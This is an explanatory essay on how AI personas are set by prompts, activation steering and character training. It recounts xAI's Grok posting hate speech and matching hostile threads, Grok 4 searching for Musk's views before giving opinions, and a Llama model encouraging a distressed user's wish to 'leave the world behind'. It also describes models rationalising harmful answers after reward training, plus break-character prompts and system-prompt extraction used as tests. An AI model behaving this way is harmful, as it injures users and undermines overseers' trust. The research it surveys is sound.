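None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. But a model infers what sort of speaker an instruction describes, and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" suggests a recognisable type of internet user. Some people who present themselves that way are merely blunt, but others use the phrase as cover for bigotry, and a model trained on their posts can reproduce the bigotry along with the bluntness. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a language model simulates characters from its training text, although xAI did not test that explanation.

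The second line let earlier posts in the thread determine much of Grok's character. In the notation of the first section, the thread, h, acted as part of the persona text. Grok would be expected to match the thread's tone, whether friendly or hateful. According to xAI, Grok reinforced leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread, and prioritized consistency with earlier posts over refusing. The third line encouraged entertaining replies, and xAI concluded that Grok sometimes ignored its core values to produce them. The same prompt reminded Grok to stay neutral, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

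Suppose the only instructions in the file on Ines, the ship's purser, were to be unafraid of offending polite people and to answer all passengers in their own tone. She might be refreshingly frank with a good-humoured passenger, but join in with a bigoted one. Following her instructions would also make her fail the fourth test, resistance to pressure.

Developers usually want a trait to pass the second test and carry over to new topics, but they can't choose which topics it affects. The Decoder reports that the New York Times measured a milder case by testing Grok's political answers under successive versions of its instructions. After xAI instructed Grok to give politically incorrect answers, it associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the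 economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A short instruction about attitude therefore affected many subjects it did not name, but did not override the model's starting dispositions on all of them.

### Training and threads as causes

xAI described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the update, which changed the prompt and not the weights θ. But the effect of a prompt always depends on θ too, and a model with a firmer disposition against hate speech might have treated the same lines as permission to be rude about tax policy.

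In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He was commenting on the published line about politically incorrect claims, because xAI had not yet named the other three. His more general point, that developers should prevent hate speech mainly in post-training or with a filter, still holds after xAI's explanation. He compared relying on one system prompt to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

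*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk publicly invited X users to contribute "divisive facts" for training Grok. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model behind the account had been trained on such material by 8 July. Messing also thought posts from X might have made the training data more hateful over time, but a gradual change would not explain a sudden outbreak.

If xAI's ablations were sound, removing the lines without changing the model reduced the offensive replies, so training can't be the whole explanation. xAI also says that its other Grok services were unaffected. But it published no counts of replies with and without each line. Outsiders can't confirm the wording from the published prompts either, because xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people does not appear anywhere in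 its history. The recovery after 12 July is also weak evidence, since xAI had changed much more than three lines by then.

The dates in press reports also don't fully match xAI's account. TIME's report dates the blamed instructions to an update on 4 July, when Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Daily Dot reports that users found strange replies from as early as 5 July, two days before the faulty code, though the published edits of that weekend could explain them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was already reporting complaints about the line on biased media on the morning of 8 July.

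xAI deleted the published line about politically incorrect claims straight after the incident but did not include it among the causes. It probably wasn't sufficient by itself. The same line was still in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July, and the main complaints about Grok 4 concerned its searches. Grok 4 was a different model, though, and people mostly met it in private chats, without a hostile thread above their question. The line may well have strengthened the other three.

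Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Messing thought this was partly right but doubted that it explained all the pro-Nazi replies. People had been posting extreme material on X long before 7 July, so the threads alone cannot explain why the replies began when they did. The threads probably help to explain why the replies multiplied, because the first ones attracted users who pressed Grok for more. In the exchange about the floods, the user asked a plainly leading question but didn't ask for a comment on anyone's surname. The most likely explanation is that the instructions encouraged offence and imitation, the threads supplied material to imitate, and the model's training had not made it refuse.

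### A surname from a meme

Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can search the web and X as one of those steps. This is retrieval-augmented generation, but unlike the character chatbots described earlier, Grok 4 decides when to search and what for, and it searches the live internet rather than a prepared persona file.

According to xAI, Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked "What is your surname?", it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from a 1992 video game. Grok had used the name on X during the outbreak, so text from the first failure caused the second. A passage about food had similarly distorted a fictional swordsman's answers, but in that case the developers had chosen the documents.

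The rule that retrieved text has no authority would not have helped much here, because the meme contained no instruction. Grok 4 treated it as evidence on a question of fact, which is what search is meant to provide for most questions. But when the question is about the model itself, the results are largely jokes, news reports and screenshots of earlier versions, and an answer based on them becomes another page that can appear in later search results.

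### Looking up Musk's opinion

Willison (2025) tested reports that Grok 4 checked Elon Musk's views before giving opinions. He asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 first stated that it had no personal opinions. It then searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

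When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements, found web pages about them and answered "Palestine". Two runs can't show that the search results determined the answer, because the model's answers vary from run to run anyway. But the searches are on record, and the model didn't answer from its own values in either run.

The wording of the question greatly affected Grok's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches, ignored the demand for a one-word answer and produced a table of arguments on each side. The Decoder reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

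Willison got the model to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt identified the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI" and told it to use a range of sources on controversial questions. Willison's best guess was that the model connected xAI with Musk, its owner, and so treated his opinion as relevant. xAI later confirmed much of this, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what the company or Musk might have said to align itself with them.

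The prompt supplied an identity and encouraged searching, and the model connected the two. It may have learned to do this in training. xAI wrote in a note on 13 July that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that the company thought part of the problem was in the weights. It is unclear from the available evidence whether anyone had trained Grok 4 to agree with Musk. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and xAI rejected it in the same note as a policy for a truth-seeking AI. xAI had not published a system card for Grok 4, which would usually describe the model's training and tests.

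### Telling Grok to trust itself

xAI changed the prompts on 15 July. One new line, which Willison (2025) quotes, required Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another covered questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. For these, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and the model should avoid searching and represent the identity it already knows. xAI later extended the ban with the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get around it by requesting a search.

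These lines rule out a bad source for Grok's persona but don't supply a better one. That is enough when a user asks for Grok's surname, because the right answer is that it doesn't have one. When a user asks for its opinion on a war, the instruction to trust its own values leaves the model to rely on its training, and Grok 4 had searched because its training didn't give it an answer. A developer could instead write the position into the prompt, for example that Grok doesn't take sides in wars and sets out the main arguments when asked. xAI published no comparison of the model's searches before and after the change.

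### Checking Grok from outside

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect unannounced prompt changes. They asked a model broad questions about society and politics and collected two batches of answers. Their software averages the embeddings of each batch and computes the cosine similarity between the two averages. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the original, the software reports a change. In 50 comparisons based on Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 comparisons without a change.

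The method assumes that the model stays the same. If a company also replaces the model, the test can detect a change but can't show whether the prompt or the weights caused it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had this problem when comparing Grok 3, in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, in July. The two versions gave opinions on abortion to different users, and the opinions themselves differed, but the study could not determine whether xAI had intended this. Grok was also the only assistant tested whose answers on gun control mirrored the identity a user had revealed when discussing abortion. This resembles the tone-matching of July 2025, although no evidence links it to the old instruction.

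Public prompts would help with such questions if they were complete and current. In August 2026 SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still had a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and the account on X. But in April Willison had described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Either he did not count xAI, or he no longer considered its collection a reliable copy of Grok's actual prompts.

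Outsiders could not repeat xAI's ablations now, even with a complete archive. The account's 8 July posts appeared before xAI released Grok 4, so Grok 3 very probably generated them, and researchers can no longer query Grok 3.

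## Prompts, activation steering and character training compared

xAI and OpenAI both turned to the prompt and to the model itself when they repaired their chatbots, but neither published a comparison of the two repairs. Researchers have compared such methods directly, though mostly on small open-weight models. In the notation of the first section, a prompt changes the text x and character training changes the weights θ. Activation steering leaves both alone and alters the numbers that the model computes on the way from x to the next token.

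### Prompts and steering vectors

To steer a model, researchers first need a direction that represents the trait. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues described an automated way to find one and called the results persona vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use the same procedure. For sycophancy, software generates five instructions that ask for flattery, five that ask for the opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers every question under every instruction. The researchers average its activations over the flattering answers, do the same for the other answers, and subtract:

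z = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

While the model writes, software adds a multiple of z to the activations a at each token:

a′ = a + αz

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Lu and colleagues note that persona vectors can also be used to detect shifts in a model's character caused by fine-tuning. The vectors come from prompts, so a trait that no instruction can produce is hard to capture this way.

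*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, vectors and fine-tuning on four models. Its most detailed results concern emotions such as anger and joy in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged which emotion the model's writing expressed and how coherent the writing was. The model also picked its current emotion from a list.

| Method | Writing showed the emotion | Self-report matched | Coherence (1–5) |
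| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| Strong vector in every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |

The strong vector produced the most emotional writing, but it was barely coherent. Prompts worked best overall, but they controlled intensity poorly. Asking for slight or intense anger made little difference to how much anger the text expressed, whereas the effect of a vector rose steadily with α. Graded wording had worked much better for Serapio-García and colleagues, but mainly on questionnaires.

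The Big Five tests are more relevant to character than the emotion tests because emotions are temporary. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured extraversion with a questionnaire, open-ended responses to situations, and a classifier that infers personality from writing. Prompts with examples separated the introverted and extraverted versions more clearly than other prompts did. But the extraverted version got the top score on nearly every item in the situations test, which suggests a caricature. A steering vector applied to a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on both the situations test and the writing measure. Fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two measures, which is another example of the gap between self-report and behaviour.

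Prompts also worked better for the other traits, although the models' default persona limited their effect. The models were already highly agreeable, so prompting them to be more agreeable could change little. Inducing some traits and emotions also had side effects. Llama refused fewer harmful requests when either a vector or a prompt steered it toward joy.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) extended the comparison to 50 behaviours. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B with either a prompt beginning "You are" or a vector applied to one of its layers. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores for four of the five groups of behaviours.

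| Behaviours | Prompt | Vector |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Types of people, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A "Marie Curie" vector, for example, may change the model's tone without making it mention radium. This fits the first section's distinction between facts and dispositions, and suggests that steering would complement retrieval, with documents supplying the persona's biography and a vector its temperament.

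However, steering's advantage for personality traits is only three points. Across all behaviours, steered replies were also much less relevant and coherent, averaging 44 and 49 out of 100, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. If the averages include the strongest settings, which made the text incoherent, careful tuning would give a better result. Bas and Novak also steered only one layer, and they warn that the judge may have rewarded exaggeration.

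Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the reason that vectors lag behind prompts. They measured how much a prompt changes the model's activations at each token and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. An ordinary vector adds the same amount everywhere. They replaced it with

a′ = a + αλ(a)z

where λ is a small function that sets the strength at each token from the activations there. They then trained λ and z, in every layer, to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed a trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, when steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones.

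| Model | Prompt | Ordinary persona vector | Trained to imitate the prompt |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

Most of the gain doesn't depend on varying the strength from token to token. Vectors of constant strength, trained in every layer, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6, nearly the same on average as those with varying strength. On formatting instructions, the best steering method beat the prompt in two of four models. Combining steering with the prompt generally worked better than the prompt alone, though it made some models less coherent.

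The best steering method in these experiments reproduces the effect of a good prompt. It saves space in the context window, but like a prompt, it works only while it is applied, and it requires access to the model's internals.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers can also copy a prompt into the weights. Askell and colleagues, whose fourteen sample conversations made a text predictor behave like an assistant, did this in 2021 under the name context distillation. They trained the model to respond without the sample conversations as it had responded with them. If s is the persona text, u the user's message and θ₀ the original weights, the aim is to find new weights θ such that

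P(r | u ; θ) ≈ P(r | s, u ; θ₀)

The left side no longer contains s, so the persona text takes up no room in the prompt and a long conversation can't dilute it.

AI companies keep most details of their character training private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a full method with code, and it builds on the same idea:

1. *Describe the character.* The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous persona is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", with the proviso that it stays respectful.
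2. *Collect pairs of replies.* A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the statements in its system prompt and answers a large set of messages in character. The student, which is the model to be trained, answers the same messages without them.
3. *Train on the preferences.* Training makes the teacher's replies more likely and the student's own replies less likely.
4. *Let the student describe itself.* The trained student writes 10,000 texts about its own character, such as letters and biographies, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides.
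5. *Train again.* The student learns from these 12,000 transcripts.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation. If r⁺ is the teacher's reply and r⁻ the student's, training increases the margin

m = log [P(r⁺ | u ; θ) / P(r⁺ | u ; θ₀)] − log [P(r⁻ | u ; θ) / P(r⁻ | u ; θ₀)]

At the start, θ equals θ₀ and m is 0. If the in-character reply becomes three times as likely and the ordinary reply half as likely, m rises to log 6, or about 1.8.

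The last two steps are meant to add details that the ten statements leave out. One student model, trained to be nonchalant, wrote an encyclopaedia entry about itself in which "Llama" stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The original statements included nothing like this. Maiya and colleagues found that this extra training helped, but they don't know exactly why.

Unlike plain context distillation, their method uses a different and much larger model as the teacher, so the student can learn to write better as well as to stay in character.

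### Orders to stop role-playing

Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and malicious ones. To test how robust the personas were, they took 500 messages and added one of eight instructions to break character. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from.

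Prompted personas broke most easily, and the models often returned to the voice of a helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training gave the best results on average.

But a prompted model that drops its role on request may just be following the instruction. If a system prompt tells Llama to be sarcastic and the user then asks for its real identity, it is sensible for Llama to answer as the helpful assistant. A model trained to be sarcastic can follow the same instruction by staying sarcastic, because sarcasm is its default. If both models are following the instruction, the experiment reveals each one's default persona but doesn't show that the trained trait would survive more pressure.

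Maiya and colleagues hypothesized that deep training should change how the assistant behaves outside role-play, and the experiment supports this. Whether a lasting default persona is an advantage depends on the product. A museum may want its guide to stay in character even when a bored visitor tells it to stop. But if someone who has just described a bereavement asks a sarcastic assistant to be serious, it should give a serious reply, and a model that can't do so has a fault.

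A fairer test would put pressure on the model's candour without mentioning roles. Suppose one copy of a model has the description of Ines, the ship's purser, in its prompt, and another copy has learned the same description in training. A passenger could plead with both to praise his weak poem. Neither would have been told to stop being Ines, so if either praised the poem, it would have failed to be candid.

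Another of the researchers' experiments avoids this problem. The original model answered the first message in its ordinary assistant's voice. The user then wrote only "Tell me more", and a trained model replied. Despite the earlier answer in a different voice, the fully trained models replied in their own personas most of the time. The classifier's scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after only the first round of training. However, the experiment did not include prompted personas, and its conversations had only two turns, far fewer than the dialogues in which Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade.

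Maiya and colleagues also had a language model judge which of two replies was more coherent, given the intended persona. They counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
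| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| First round of training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

With Gemma, training and prompting scored about the same, given a margin of error of about six points. The researchers had the impression that prompted Gemma exaggerated its personas less than prompted Llama and Qwen did. The high figures for Llama and Qwen call for some caution because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher. The trained students had learned from its writing, so it may have scored their replies higher for resembling its own. Repeating the comparison with a different model or people as judges could settle this.

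To measure the training's broader effects, the researchers offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge inferred the choice from the reply. After 25,000 replies, the researchers ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models also chose traits opposed to the persona less often, although the statements had described only the desired traits.

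This method avoids questionnaires, but the choices are still about manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. The training also had some side effects. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses of ability only for the malicious persona, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% after training on a persona devoted to human flourishing.

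### One description, prompted and trained

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, provide a cleaner comparison, which concerns decisions. They used the same description first as a system prompt and then as the basis for training, with a copy of the student model as the teacher. They chose risk aversion because an AI system that prefers a modest, certain reward to a gamble might cooperate for a smaller payment, even if its goals conflict with people's.

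Their character descriptions include lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and also give an exact target. The value of x dollars to the agent is

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

This determines how much a gamble is worth. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 ≈ 0.684, and the equivalent certain sum is −100 × ln 0.684 ≈ $38. The agent therefore shouldn't always choose the safe option. It should take a certain $40 over the gamble, but take the gamble over a certain $30.

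During training, the student answered open-ended questions about decisions in areas such as personal finance and charity. A frozen copy with the description in its system prompt calculated how likely it would have been to write each token of each answer, and training moved the student towards those probabilities. The training did not include the test format, a menu of options with numerical odds.

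The prompt made two Gemma and two Qwen models much more risk-averse, all to a similar degree. This is further evidence that persona text can change decisions when it describes the disposition being tested. Training nearly reproduced the prompt's effect in both Gemma models but had a much smaller effect in the Qwen models.

The ranking changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by hiding the decision in a longer task or having the model act through a software tool. The best trained version of each Qwen model then did better than the same model with the prompt, choosing correctly in 90% and 95% of cases. Training can therefore carry a trait to new situations better than the text it came from. But these were the best of twelve versions of each model, and Gemma did not show the same result.

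Training had broader effects, but it also introduced errors. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles in every test item close to the threshold. All four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended. A developer can quickly delete a bad line from a prompt, but removing such a side effect from the weights requires retraining.

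None of these tests involved a long conversation or a user arguing for the gamble. The researchers treat the prompt as an upper reference point for training, though it gives no protection once someone removes it.

### How firmly training holds the default

Character training makes a persona the default, so its stability depends on how stable defaults are. Lu and colleagues' experiments on ordinary assistants are the best evidence on this. For each of their 275 roles, they collected 1,200 replies and discarded those in which the model had not really played the role. The Assistant Axis compares the average activations in the remaining replies with those of the normal assistant:

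v = mean activations as the assistant − mean activations across the roles

A reply's position on this axis, ⟨h, v⟩, measures how far its activations h point in the assistant's direction v. The researchers also steered models without post-training from two model families along the axis. Steering made these models produce more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful people, so post-training seems to build the assistant partly from human types already represented in the model.

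To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each subject. Help with code or writing kept the models close to the assistant. Conversations resembling therapy, and philosophical ones about AI, moved them away. Particular kinds of message stood out:

- *Towards the assistant:* requests for a checklist, technical questions, edits to a text and practical advice.
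- *Away from it:* emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, accusations that it was hiding behind its training, and requests to write in a particular voice.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depends largely on the latest message, not only on the length of the conversation. In one example, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several requests for explanations, it returned to the assistant's usual range and refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the attempts. Practical questions also tend to return assigned personas to the default.

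Replies close to the assistant persona were very rarely harmful, but a model far from it is not necessarily dangerous. Qwen playing an angel and Qwen playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon often gave harmful answers. Prompts that assigned a malicious persona got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Some of the worst replies came without any attempt to manipulate the model. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B gradually became a distressed user's close companion and finally encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind.

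Lu and colleagues limited the movement with activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. A reply at 7 is unchanged because the minimum is 0. If a reply is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v to raise it to 5. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

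Capping reduced harmful replies to the malicious-persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the results on four tests of ability. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that worked best on these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller. When they replayed the worst conversations with the cap, the models gave more careful replies and suggested contact with other people. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker but refused or redirected the unethical requests. The cap might also flatten a harmless character such as Ines, but this has not been tested.

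Lu and colleagues' conclusion that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the assistant persona is a concern for character training too. A trained trait needs no reminder in the prompt, but the conversation can still move the model away from it. The trained model can also still take on other characters. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona hardly visible under the default prompt can appear strongly when a system prompt calls for it. Lu and colleagues didn't study the most capable models or any that used step-by-step reasoning, but Ding and colleagues' results for newer models suggest that progress since then has been uneven.

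### Later training against the character

Later training can change a model's weights again. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including rules to avoid harm, be honest and prefer certain American cheeses. They trained it using documents about the rules, context distillation and rewards for following the constitution. This worked well by most measures. The trained models almost always picked a preferred cheese, and they stopped answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, which the original model sometimes answered.

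The researchers then rewarded the models for answering those disguised requests. After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of them and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the original and character-trained models differed little. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other messages at the same time slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

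The constitution still influenced the character-trained models' reasoning, even when they broke its rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all.

Refusals stayed far below their earlier level even after the constitution was put back into the developer message. A prompt is therefore a poor remedy when training has rewarded the opposite behaviour strongly enough. The experiment was deliberately harsh, and few developers would knowingly reward harmful answers. But a company can reward the wrong thing by accident, as OpenAI did when it used users' ratings to train GPT-4o.

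### Claude's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic uses training for the lasting parts of Claude's character and prompts for the parts that depend on the product or the date. It sets out the lasting parts in a public constitution, which it uses in training. Maiya and colleagues note that the 2023 version consisted of instructions for choosing the better of two replies. The January 2026 version describes Claude's values and character at length and gives reasons for them.

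Khursheed and colleagues cite research in which explaining the values behind rules helped good behaviour carry over to new situations. In their own experiment, though, models trained on rules alone held up about as well as models that had also learned a reason for them. They gave American national interest as the reason, even for the rule against harm, so the result is weak evidence about a constitution that appeals to ethics.

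Under the 2026 constitution, a business can use its system prompt to give Claude another name and personality. The persona may not replace Claude's basic principles, and Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from role to role. Ines could be blunt, and her prompt could give her a port town and a father who repaired clocks, but an instruction to cheat the passengers should have no effect.

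The system prompts Anthropic publishes for its apps cover smaller matters, such as current information and wording habits, and Anthropic can revise them without retraining the model. Developers who use Claude through the API don't receive these prompts, so until they write their own instructions, Claude's character comes from training alone.

Anthropic does not claim full control over that character. It writes in its summary of the Assistant Axis research that the assistant's personality ultimately depends on "countless associations latent in training data". The constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, but only tests of the trained model can establish how much of that character Claude has acquired.
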